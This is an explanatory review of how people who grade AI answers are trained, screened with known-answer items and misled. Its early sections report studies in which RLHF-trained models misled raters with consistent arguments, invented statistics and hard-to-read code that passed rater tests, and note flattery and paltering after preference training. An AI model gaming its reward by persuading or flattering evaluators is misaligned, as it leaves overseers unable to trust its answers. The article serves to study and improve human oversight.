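# Training people to judge AI answers: rater training, known-answer items and inoculation against persuasive errors

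## Why do raters approve wrong answers, and what could training change?

AI developers depend on people called raters to judge their systems' answers. Raters are also called annotators, labellers, evaluators or graders. A rater reads a question and either one answer or two competing answers, then records a verdict: right or wrong, better or worse, or a score out of five. Some raters are anonymous members of the public who spend a minute on the task, and others are specialists. In *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, Hornstein and Weinberg describe a growing business of hiring lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates as contractors to grade what AI models write.

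Raters can accept a wrong answer (false approval) or reject a correct one (false rejection). False approval is especially concerning because wrong answers can be fluent, confident and well argued, and because developers train their models on raters' verdicts. Rater training tries to reduce both kinds of mistake. Its methods include worked examples with a shared standard, practice on known-answer items (items whose correct verdict the organiser already has), feedback on past mistakes, and inoculation, which warns raters about manipulation they will face and shows them weakened examples of it with refutations.

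### What the ratings are for

Developers use ratings to compare models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors type a prompt and choose the better of two models' outputs, and companies quote the resulting scores in their advertising. Developers also use ratings to train models, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a sample of outputs, and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to predict how the raters would judge other outputs. The language model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use a reward model because paying people to read every answer would cost too much.

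*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an answer is correct, whether a rater with limited time approves it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Training directly optimises only the score. If raters favour answers that contain statistics, real or invented, the reward model learns to score those answers higher and the language model learns to include statistics, even if nobody intends to deceive. Correctness improves with the score only to the extent that raters can recognise it.

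*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The paper also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became too flattering to be reliable. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect evaluator score rose by 48%, to more than 80%. Empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) also became more common on the Marketplace benchmark.

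### The 2024 study of misled raters

Wen and colleagues used two tasks to measure what happens to human raters when a model goes through this process. The reading task used questions from QuALITY, a dataset of passages about 5,000 tokens (several thousand words) long, with each question cut down to the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. The model picked an option and wrote an argument for it. The rater saw the passage, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for a problem from APPS, a collection of algorithmic exercises. The program counted as correct if it passed all the APPS tests for that problem, 34 on average. The rater had ten minutes and could write test cases and run the code.

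The raters were experienced and careful. For reading, the researchers hired 45 native English speakers on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For programming, they hired 20 people with Python experience, mainly students of computer science or electronic engineering. After everyone had judged ten warm-up items, the researchers dropped people whose accuracy was very low, who agreed blindly with the model, who submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's work, or who wrote careless tests. That left 35 raters for reading and 10 for programming. Raters earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. For programs, pay ranged from $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence to $1 for a wrong verdict given with full confidence.

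The models, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, were small, with about 7 billion parameters each. The researchers ran RLHF in three set-ups. Two used reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about reading questions ("task-specific") and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences ("general"). For programs, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. Raters then judged outputs on 250 questions per task without knowing whether each output came from before or after RLHF.

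| Set-up | Change in approval | Raters' overall error, before → after | False approval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the general reading set-up it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025). Wen and colleagues measured false approval only on questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the model failing different questions cannot explain its rise.

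Laziness can't explain the rise in errors either. On reading questions, raters used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On programs, they spent a little longer on the later version (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones. Error rates rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of raters in the three set-ups, so a few gullible individuals don't account for the result.

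After RLHF, errors in the outputs were harder to spot. Before it, the reading model often argued for one option and ended up defending the other, or invented evidence unrelated to its claim, and raters noticed. Afterwards, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence looked relevant. One rater accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. The later programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made them hard to read, so raters relied on running tests, and wrong programs passed those tests. In one case, the later program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones, while the earlier, tidier program passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test.

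Wen and colleagues also ran a control that rewarded correctness instead of predicted approval. False approval rose far less, which suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

The study did not test whether training reduces rater errors, because all the raters went through the same warm-up and the comparison was between two versions of a model. The figures therefore show how often screened, paid and lightly trained raters still fail, but not what effect better training would have.

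### What later work changes

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, is the most direct follow-up and reports two serious faults in the code behind the reading experiments. The software cut the stories so short during training that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to settle the question. The reward model was not given the stories at all. Under these conditions, a model could learn to sound convincing without learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the general set-up with the original faults, their model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time. When they supplied full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the model reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

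They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. For programs, they found a milder version of the flaw, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut off, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the truncation explained most of the effect. The original researchers defended their design in a reply attached to the version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They wrote that truncation is common in RLHF software and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to check a long reference.

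The critique is more convincing. The 2024 study's set-up was faulty, so it doesn't prove that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But its findings about raters still hold. They had the passage in front of them and money at stake, and they still accepted about two thirds of the later model's wrong answers on the reading task. The model's arguments persuaded them, however it came to write them. We can't tell from the study how large the effect would be with current models, which are far more capable.

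*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the explanation attached to an AI's answer helps a reader tell if the answer is right. As two open models went through successive stages of training, their accuracy rose steeply, but the usefulness of their explanations stayed flat or fell, and the declines were mainly on wrong answers. One test used wrong answers to school arithmetic problems that raters had accepted when they saw the answer alone. When raters also saw the explanation, they caught 71.7% of these errors before one of the models went through preference training, and 60.2% afterwards. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to produce the least checkable explanations. The raters were AI models, which the researchers had compared with only 19 students on 40 mathematics questions, so the finding needs repeating with people.

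Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants weren't told the correct answers, an assistant that had given only wrong advice still persuaded them 48% of the time, at least as often as one that had always been right (38%). People did not work out from the conversations alone that the assistant was unreliable. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, the figure for the wrong assistant was 21%. In the quiz experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet misled quiz takers more often than paid human persuaders did, but most quiz takers still avoided the wrong answers.

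### Discernment and threshold

When a training course lowers false approval, raters may have learned to spot errors, to reject more answers whether right or wrong, or both. Signal detection theory, a standard mathematical framework from the study of perception, separates these two effects.

Suppose that each answer produces some amount of doubt in the rater. Wrong answers produce more doubt on average, but the two groups overlap: some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. Discernment is how far apart the groups lie. The threshold is how much doubt the rater needs before rejecting. If the doubt in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the curves is

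d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A rater who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones has d′ = 0.253 − (−0.842), or about 1.10. A d′ of zero means that the rater cannot tell the groups apart.

Two colleagues of that baseline rater have taken different courses. The suspicious rater has only lowered the threshold for rejecting an answer, while the sharper rater has learned to spot more errors.

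| Rater | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Accuracy, half the answers wrong | Accuracy, a tenth wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 70% | 78% |
| Suspicious | 75% | 34% | 1.09 | 70.5% | 67% |
| Sharper | 75% | 20% | 1.52 | 77.5% | 79.5% |

The suspicious rater and the sharper rater both approve 25% of wrong answers, so the false approval rate alone can't distinguish them. When half the items are wrong, as is common in experiments, suspicion even appears to improve accuracy by half a percentage point. But it does more harm when most answers are right. In a batch of 1,000 answers with 100 wrong ones, the suspicious rater catches 15 more errors than the baseline rater but rejects 126 more correct answers. This is the main worry about inoculation, since a warning about manipulation could easily lower raters' threshold for rejecting answers without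 making them better at spotting errors.

Plain accuracy can also mislead. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a rater who approves everything scores 90% when a tenth of the answers are wrong, which is higher than all three raters in the table. A sound test of training therefore reports both error rates, or a measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of wrong answers rejected against the share of right answers rejected at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer raises more doubt than a randomly chosen right one. Under the bell-curve assumption, it is about 0.78 for the baseline and suspicious raters and 0.86 for the sharper one.

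The same reasoning helps explain the rise in false approval in the 2024 results. In the task-specific reading set-up, raters' overall error reached 58.5%. The reading model was right about half the time, so greater leniency alone could have pushed error no higher than about 50%. The higher figure implies that raters approved wrong answers more readily than right ones, which means they had lost discernment and not merely become more lenient.

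### What training might change

Training could improve raters' understanding of the standard they are applying. A rater may see that an answer has a weak source but not know whether that makes it "incorrect". Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, found that evaluators of chatbot answers often confused criteria such as correctness, relevance, bias and consistency. Clear definitions and worked examples address this confusion directly, and it looks like the easiest cause of false approval to correct through training.

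Training might improve raters' attention and effort. Oliveira and colleagues also saw evaluators rely more on surface features as the tasks grew denser, and better checking habits might slow that shift. But Wen's raters were already working hard for accuracy bonuses. Three minutes is too short to read a passage of several thousand words, and training can't change that. At best, it could improve how raters use the time, for instance by teaching them to check the lines supposedly quoted in an argument.

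Raters also respond to persuasive cues such as confidence, fluency, a neat statistic or a compliment. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, and that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best. The second finding is a correlation with a personality trait, so it does not show that a course could produce the same resistance. Cues are hard to teach about because many of them are useful. An argument that contradicts itself is probably wrong, and Wen's raters did well by looking for contradictions until they judged a model that no longer produced them. Teaching raters that a smooth argument proves little helps only if they have better evidence to turn to. Otherwise they can only distrust smooth arguments in general, many of which are correct.

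Training of this sort does not supply subject knowledge. A rater who knows no pharmacology cannot detect a false claim about a drug dose by reading it more carefully. Zhu and colleagues offer indirect evidence from AI raters. Rewriting explanations in a simpler or more orderly style did not reliably help the raters judge factual answers, because it did not give them the information they lacked. Flagging doubtful claims after a stronger model had checked them did help, with every model and on both sets of factual questions tested. The gains were modest, between 0.026 and 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

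A course might still teach such a rater to notice when a question is beyond their ability to judge, and to say so. That helps only if the organiser wants raters to report it. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure" about a program, so they paid $2 for that answer, the same as for a moderately confident wrong verdict.

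## Which kinds of rater training improve accuracy?

Psychologists have studied rater training longest in workplaces, where employers use managers' ratings of employees to decide on promotions. In a typical experiment, volunteers watch videos of people at work and rate each person on several dimensions, such as leadership. Researchers measure accuracy by how closely these ratings match the scores a panel of experts has already agreed on. Most of this research concerns frame-of-reference training, which gives raters a shared standard to apply, and rater-error training, which tells them which mistakes to avoid.

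### Teaching a standard

*Beyond rating accuracy* (Gorman, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes a frame-of-reference session of about 45 minutes in which trainees learn to rate executives who play a sales manager meeting with a subordinate.

1. The trainer reads out the definition of each dimension: analysis, decisiveness, leadership, confrontation and interpersonal sensitivity.
2. The trainer describes behaviour at different levels of each rating scale. Signs of leadership, for instance, include stating the purpose of the meeting and asking for the employee's views.
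3. Trainees watch a practice video and rate it. The person in it does well on some dimensions and badly on others, so a single overall impression won't produce the right scores.
4. The group looks at everyone's ratings on a whiteboard and discusses them.
5. The trainer reveals the target score for each dimension and explains the reasons for it.

Gorman and colleagues pooled four studies of this session, with 471 students. Of these, 302 were randomly assigned to the session and 169 to a control session of the same length. Control students received the same rating form and definitions, but then watched a general film about assessing performance. Afterwards, all students rated two videos, one that experts had judged weak and one they had judged strong.

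Trained raters and the control group gave the strong performance similar overall ratings, 3.86 and 3.93 out of 5. They differed more on the weak performance, which trained raters scored at 2.67 and the control group at 2.94. Trained raters also varied less among themselves. The gap between the two performances, divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was about 2.2 for trained raters and 1.5 for the control group. This ratio is a rough counterpart of d′, so the training seems to have improved discernment. If it had only made raters harsher, both scores would have fallen by a similar amount.

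This result is encouraging because overrating poor work resembles false approval. But the research team had picked videos in which good and bad behaviour was easy to see, whereas the wrong answers that fooled Wen's raters looked sound. There were only two videos, so some other difference between the executives, such as age or attractiveness, could also have affected the ratings. The control group had no practice video, so practice alone might explain part of the gap.

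Cesare and Dickinson (1995), in *The Effects of Rater Training and Practice and Feedback*, tried to separate the effects of the different parts of the course. They randomly assigned 99 students to frame-of-reference training, basic instructions only, or "cognitive modelling", in which an expert watches a video and thinks aloud about what to notice and how to score it. Within each group, students did zero, one or three rounds of practice. The next day, everyone rated seven role-played interviews. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings, but extra practice made no difference, even though students in the frame-of-reference and cognitive modelling groups saw the expert scores after each round.

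Practice may still help. Each combination of course and practice had only 11 students, too few to detect a modest benefit. The frame-of-reference course took three and a half hours before any practice rounds and already included definitions, examples, discussion and a demonstration video with expert scores. *Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment* with a more demanding control group, found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

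Group discussion may matter less in rater training than it seems to. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training on Rater Accuracy*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to train in groups or to work through similar material at their own pace and meet individually with a trainer. He expected the groups to do better, but when all the raters scored the same 50 essays, the two methods were equally effective. This result is useful for organisers whose raters work online and never meet.

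### Teaching errors to avoid

Rater-error training, an older method, targets errors such as leniency (scoring everyone too high), halo (letting one strong or weak quality influence the scores for all the others) and central tendency (avoiding both ends of the scale). Raczynski describes a 1978 course in which the trainer defined such errors, showed graphs of the scoring patterns they produce, and had trainees practise recognising those patterns. The course's designers assumed that raters who made fewer of these errors would be more accurate.

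Bernardin and Pence tested that assumption in 1980. According to Raczynski, they randomly assigned 72 students to no training, error training or an early form of frame-of-reference training. The students then rated two instructors on 13 dimensions. The error-training group showed less leniency and halo, but its ratings were significantly less accurate than those of both other groups.

Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, randomly assigned 108 people to error training, "accuracy training" (a form of frame-of-reference training), both or neither. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but did not improve accuracy. Raters who took both courses were less accurate than those who took accuracy training alone.

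The usual explanation is that error training teaches a new "response set", meaning a habitual pattern of answering. If an instructor is well organised, explains things clearly and is kind to students, an accurate rater gives high scores on all three dimensions. A rater who has just learned that uniform scores are a sign of halo may lower one of them to make the set look more varied, which meets the standards of the course but makes the scores less accurate. Similarly, a warning about leniency encourages lower scores without showing raters which performances deserve them. In signal detection terms, the warning moves the rater's threshold without improving discernment.

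Pulakos notes that some earlier research found a weak positive relationship between halo and accuracy. This is plausible if people who are good at one part of a job tend to be good at the others.

The evidence doesn't show that error training always reduces accuracy. In a 1979 experiment by Borman, which Raczynski also reviews, 123 raters either took no training or watched example interviews and discussed how each might lead a rater into error, and the training did not significantly change accuracy. The line between error training and frame-of-reference training is also unclear. Raczynski classes a 1975 course by Latham, Wexley and Pursell as an early frame-of-reference course because it showed trainees specific performances that could tempt them into errors, while Pulakos used it as the model for her error training. Whether trainees learn what a good performance looks like seems to matter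 more than what the course is called.

Limited time could also explain the results of Pulakos's combined course. Raczynski reports that each session in the published version of Pulakos's experiment lasted 75 minutes. If that included the combined session, its raters had less time to learn the standard. Even so, the warnings about errors did not make up for the lost time.

### How dependable is the benefit?

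In *Rater training for performance appraisal*, a meta-analysis of 29 studies, Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) found that frame-of-reference training had a large positive effect on accuracy. Besides the two main kinds of course, they covered performance dimension training, which familiarises raters with the qualities they will score, and behavioural observation training, which focuses on noticing what people do.

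*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the analysis with over four times as many studies and again found that frame-of-reference training improved accuracy. The benefit appeared greatest for "differential accuracy", a measure based on how closely a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' scores from one person to the next. A rater who scores everyone one point too low can still do perfectly on this measure. It is therefore closer to discernment than to strictness, and the gain suggests that frame-of-reference training does more than move raters' thresholds.

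Trials in medicine have been less favourable. In a mini-CEX (mini-clinical evaluation exercise), a senior doctor watches a trainee with a patient and scores the trainee's skills. In *Effect of rater training on reliability and accuracy of mini-CEX scores*, Cook, Dupras and colleagues (2009) randomly assigned doctors to attend a training workshop for these assessors either immediately or later, with the later group serving as a control. Training improved neither accuracy nor agreement between raters, but it raised the doctors' average confidence from 3.8 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

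When the doctors rated live encounters, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that normally runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.18 before the workshop to 0.34 afterwards. This was probably because the people they rated afterwards differed more from one another, not because the raters had improved, since the standard error of measurement, the typical size of the error in a score, hardly changed. A team that relied on the before-and-after correlations could have wrongly concluded that the workshop had worked.

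Other medical trials had similar results. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity of technical skill assessments*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training, then had them score trainees who were suturing and tying knots. The training had no significant effect on the four assessment tools. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of the field, includes a 2014 study by Weitz and colleagues in which 21 doctors scored videos of students performing physical examinations. Four days earlier, some of the doctors had attended a 90-minute workshop where they scored and discussed four videos. They gave lower scores than the untrained doctors but were not measurably more accurate.

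Training helped students in psychology experiments but not these doctors, and prior experience may explain the difference. Most of Gorman's students had never rated anyone's performance, so the course gave them their first standard. Experienced doctors already have standards they have developed over years, and a short workshop may not change them.

The 2024 study *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* is consistent with this explanation. It describes a new form for scoring junior doctors' teaching, which was unfamiliar to the raters and gave them plenty to learn. Their intraclass correlation was 0.04 before training, meaning almost no agreement, and 0.64 afterwards. Exact agreement with the expert rating improved by 36%. But this was a small before-and-after comparison, which is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The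 medical evidence overall is also thin. Vergis, Leung and Roberston (2020), in *Rater Training in Medical Education*, searched seven databases and found only 14 prospective studies of whether training improves doctors' ratings of trainees.

### Training online workers

Many people who grade AI answers are more like online gig workers than managers or doctors. *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks* (Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) compared ways of training workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers answered questions that usually needed several web searches, and those without training got about half of them right.

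Workers in the control group went straight to five test questions. The others first did two training tasks, in one of four forms:

- **Solving more tasks.** Workers answered two extra questions, without learning that these were training.
- **Trying first, then seeing the solution.** Workers answered the same two questions and then saw the correct answer with an expert's step-by-step solution.
- **Studying expert examples.** Workers read the expert solutions without attempting the questions, and had to spend at least 30 seconds on the page.
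- **Checking other workers' solutions.** Workers read two solutions by earlier workers, some right and some wrong, and answered questions about their quality.

| Training | Average accuracy | Workers who finished all tasks | Average training payment per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 38% | $0 |
| Solving more tasks | 55% | 19% | $2.43 |
| Trying first, then seeing the solution | 52% | 19% | $2.44 |
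| Studying expert examples | 61% | 39% | $0.20 |
| Checking other workers' solutions | 56% | 29% | $1.00 |

The accuracy figures cover only workers who finished. On this measure, studying expert examples was the only training that significantly outperformed no training. When Doroudi and colleagues counted every test answer instead, checking other workers' solutions also outperformed no training. The difference between checking solutions and studying expert examples was not significant.

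The dropout rates make the result for expert examples more convincing. About the same share of workers finished in that group as in the control group, so the two sets of finishers are reasonably comparable. In the two groups that had to solve extra questions, only half as many people finished. If those who left were less able or less motivated, the accuracy figures for those groups are too high. The payments don't include the cost of having an expert write the examples, which an organiser pays only once.

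Workers who tried a problem before reading the expert solution learned less than those who only read the same solution. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that the try-first group looked for what they had got wrong and skipped the rest. Four of the test questions had a tempting halfway answer, a correct intermediate step that workers often gave as the final answer. Halfway answers made up a smaller share of errors in the try-first group than in any other. On the one question without a tempting halfway answer, 26% of the group's answers were right, compared with 43% for untrained workers. The try-first workers appear to have learned to avoid a particular mistake without learning a better way to search. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

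In a second experiment, Doroudi and colleagues looked for a cheaper substitute for expert examples. New workers checked other people's solutions, always seeing a longer one second, and scored about the same as workers who read expert examples (60% and 59%). Among the 34 who happened to check a medium-length solution and then a long one, average accuracy was 74%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the data, so the result needs to be replicated. A solution's correctness seemed to matter less than how much of its author's reasoning it showed. Workers also answered questions about quality as part of checking, which may have taught them what a thorough solution contains.

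All these workers were learning to find answers rather than grade them, but the skills overlap because a rater who checks a factual answer often has to search for the correct one. Doroudi and colleagues also cite work closer to grading, in which Mitra and colleagues found that giving workers examples and then a qualification test improved the quality of their data annotations.

Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, tested a longer programme. They randomly assigned workers to one of four procedures for writing multiple-choice reading questions that were meant to be hard for AI models but clear to people. The baseline group only wrote questions. A second group also wrote one to three sentences explaining each question. The other two groups took a tutorial and then went through three rounds of writing, feedback and selection.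 In one of these groups, experts gave the feedback and chose who continued. In the other, the best-performing workers did most of this.

The table shows how much better people did than two AI models on questions where every annotator agreed on the answer. A larger gap means the questions were harder for the model but still clear to people.

| Procedure | Gap with RoBERTa | Gap with UnifiedQA | Cost per question |
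|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 points | 2.9 points | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 points | 2.9 points | $2.00 |
| Training, with feedback mostly from other workers | 9.7 points | 1.4 points | $5.00 |
| Training, with feedback from experts | 13.9 points | 6.7 points | $3.76 |

Expert feedback and selection produced the hardest questions for both models. Including the experts' time raises the cost to $4.23 per question, still less than the version that relied on other workers. Asking workers for explanations did not help, and many reused the same explanation or wrote something trivial.

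This result is only indirect evidence about graders, because these workers wrote questions and did not judge answers. It also doesn't separate the effect of training from that of selection. Only 20% of the 150 people who completed the tutorial reached the final round, so the good results may come partly from choosing able writers. This may not matter to an organiser who just wants good work, but it makes the result weaker evidence that people can learn to judge better.

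The failure of written explanations suggests that making raters justify their verdicts may not be enough. Nangia and colleagues cite a more promising variation by Drapeau and colleagues, in which workers justified a judgment, read someone else's justification and then reconsidered. This significantly improved the accuracy of their annotations. Workers could compare their own reasons with another person's, much as raters do in the discussion in a frame-of-reference session.

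### Warning signs or a checking procedure?

Together, these experiments favour teaching people who grade AI answers a procedure over teaching them a list of suspicious features, such as a confident tone, a convenient statistic or a compliment to the reader. In the procedure, graders decide what a correct answer would have to establish, find the claim on which the answer depends, check that claim against the passage or by running a test, and only then give a verdict. None of the experiments compared the two approaches on AI answers.

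Giving trainees a list of suspicious features can fail in the same way as rater-error training. They can follow the list by changing their pattern of verdicts, for instance by rejecting more answers that contain statistics, without checking whether the statistics are true. Unlike rater-error training, which warns about patterns in the rater's own scores, a list describes the answer, and some features really are more common in wrong answers. But these features may stop being useful signs, as Wen's raters found with contradictions. The benefit can also be narrow, since workers in Doroudi's try-first group avoided the trap they had learned about but did no better where it was absent.

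Pulakos's raters did worse when error training accompanied the accuracy course, so teaching both carries a risk. If a course mentions suspicious features at all, it should present them as reasons to check a claim, not to reject an answer. For example, a rater who sees a statistic that looks invented should look up the relevant line of the passage and base the verdict on what it says.

If every polished answer in a course turns out to be wrong, trainees will learn to distrust polish. A frame-of-reference course for AI answers would therefore need both polished and clumsy answers, with right and wrong examples of each. An expert could check each answer aloud, as in cognitive modelling, so that trainees see how to reach the verdict as well as the verdict itself.

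In Doroudi's study, workers who had studied expert examples spent an average of 9.6 minutes on each test question, compared with 8.3 minutes for untrained workers. If the time limit is as short as the one in Wen's reading task, raters may be unable to finish the procedure they learned.

Training may also do less for specialists. The lawyers and doctors whom AI companies hire as graders probably already have firm standards of their own, like Cook's doctors and unlike Gorman's students. A short course could make them more confident without making them more accurate, and an organiser who asked only whether they found it useful would not notice.

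## How are known-answer items built and used, and when do they mislead?

To find out whether a course has made raters more accurate, organisers can test them on known-answer items. They also use these items to choose raters, monitor their work, remove the weakest and decide how much each vote should count. All these uses can mislead if the items contain only obvious mistakes, because raters can score well on them and still approve wrong answers that sound convincing.

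### Quizzes, hidden checks and removal

Known-answer items became common in crowdsourcing, where a company splits a large job into small tasks for online workers. *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010) describes the system at CrowdFlower, a company that ran such jobs. Workers saw a search query next to a product and labelled the product "Matching", "Not Matching", "Off Topic" or "Spam". An iPhone case counted as "Not Matching" for the query "iphone" because most people who type that want the phone.

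Workers had to pass an entry quiz of 20 known-answer pairs before they could earn anything, and 116 of the 149 who started it passed. During the paid work, they labeled five known-answer pairs for every 20 ordinary ones. The software flagged each mistake on the known-answer pairs and showed an explanation. It warned workers whose accuracy dropped too low and blocked those who did not improve.

Appen, a company that supplies workers to label data, describes a similar combination of quiz and checks in its *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*. Appen's customers set the pass mark, the length of the quiz and how often checks appear. They can also hide the answers, so that workers never find out which items are checks. This makes it harder for workers to share the answers, but they also learn nothing from their mistakes.

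When platforms remove a weak rater, they typically discard all of that person's work, and other workers then have to redo it, as Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods*. In the slides for a talk, Ipeirotis (2011) argued that a fixed cut-off also gives good workers no reason to do better than the pass mark and removes decent workers whose answers are still useful. He proposed instead paying the full price to workers who meet the required standard and less to weaker ones, depending on how many workers of that quality the customer would have to combine to reach the standard.

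### How AI developers screen raters

For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on human feedback, the data-labelling company Scale AI handled quality control, sometimes by comparing raters' choices with a small number of labels from the researchers. The researchers assessed the data only afterwards. When choosing among four summaries, raters had picked the same one as the researchers 38% of the time.

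For their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020), the researchers took charge of screening. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they saw immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. Raters stayed on if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. After that, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters. Most batches also included a recurring comparison between an early model's summaries and ones written by people. The researchers tracked how often raters preferred the early model, because a change would have suggested that their standards were drifting. The rate stayed roughly constant.

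On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other (73%). Where the researchers had discussed the comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time. A single researcher's opinion was therefore a poor answer key, and discussion produced a much better one.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried excluding the raters with the poorest agreement from the reward model's data, but it did not help. They had already dismissed their lowest performers, so this doesn't show that removing raters is useless, but it supports Ipeirotis's view that imperfect raters still contribute something.

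In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues describe how they selected raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank several outputs, with a flexible cut-off of 75% for each. They also scored the responses candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, with a target of at least 6 out of 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups candidates felt able to judge.

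Raters on that project put helpfulness above truthfulness when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A helpful answer containing a false statement could therefore win under the first set of instructions and lose under the second. An organiser who changed the instructions without revising the answer key would penalise raters for following the new ones.

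More recent projects use similar methods:

- *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a large collection of preferences between AI responses. During training, 9.4% of the tasks were attention tests, and a group of annotators could not move on to the main work until they had passed at least 85% of these tests between them. The project removed more than 350 annotators who failed several checks.
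- For *HPSv3* (2025), annotators compared pairs of images made from the same text prompt. To qualify, they had to match the answer key on at least 16 of 20 pairs, drawn from 600 that professional artists had judged.
- *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026) required annotators to answer seven out of ten background questions about a research paper before they evaluated videos explaining it. An AI model, GPT-4o, marked their answers.
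- *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) relied on agreement between annotators. Three to five people judged each pair of responses, and the researchers kept the three judgments that were closest to one another.

These screens can pick out people who pay attention, share the organiser's taste or know the subject. But someone could pass any of them and still approve a well-argued wrong answer.

### What a short quiz reveals

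Chance plays a large part in short quizzes. If a rater has the same probability p of judging each item correctly, the probability of exactly k correct verdicts out of n is

C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Adding up this probability for every passing score gives the chance of passing. The table shows the results for a rater who is 70% accurate and one who is 90% accurate. The last column supposes that equal numbers of both apply.

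| Pass mark | 70% accurate rater passes | 90% accurate rater passes | Share of those admitted who are only 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 out of 10 | 65% | 99% | 40% |
| 8 out of 10 | 38% | 93% | 29% |
| 16 out of 20 | 24% | 96% | 20% |
| 32 out of 40 | 11% | 98% | 10% |

The quizzes in the last three rows all have a pass mark of 80%, but the 10-item quiz passes more than three times as many weak raters as the 40-item quiz. If a rater scores 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy is about 44% to 97%.

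Raising the pass mark on a short quiz mainly shifts its errors towards rejecting good raters. *CounterCount* (2026) used a quiz to choose people to count things in images. Candidates had to answer at least eight questions with 87.5% accuracy, which allowed one mistake in eight. The researchers calculated that requiring a perfect score would have turned away about a fifth of excellent annotators. That figure fits people who are about 97% accurate. A rater who is 90% accurate would miss at least one of eight questions more than half the time.

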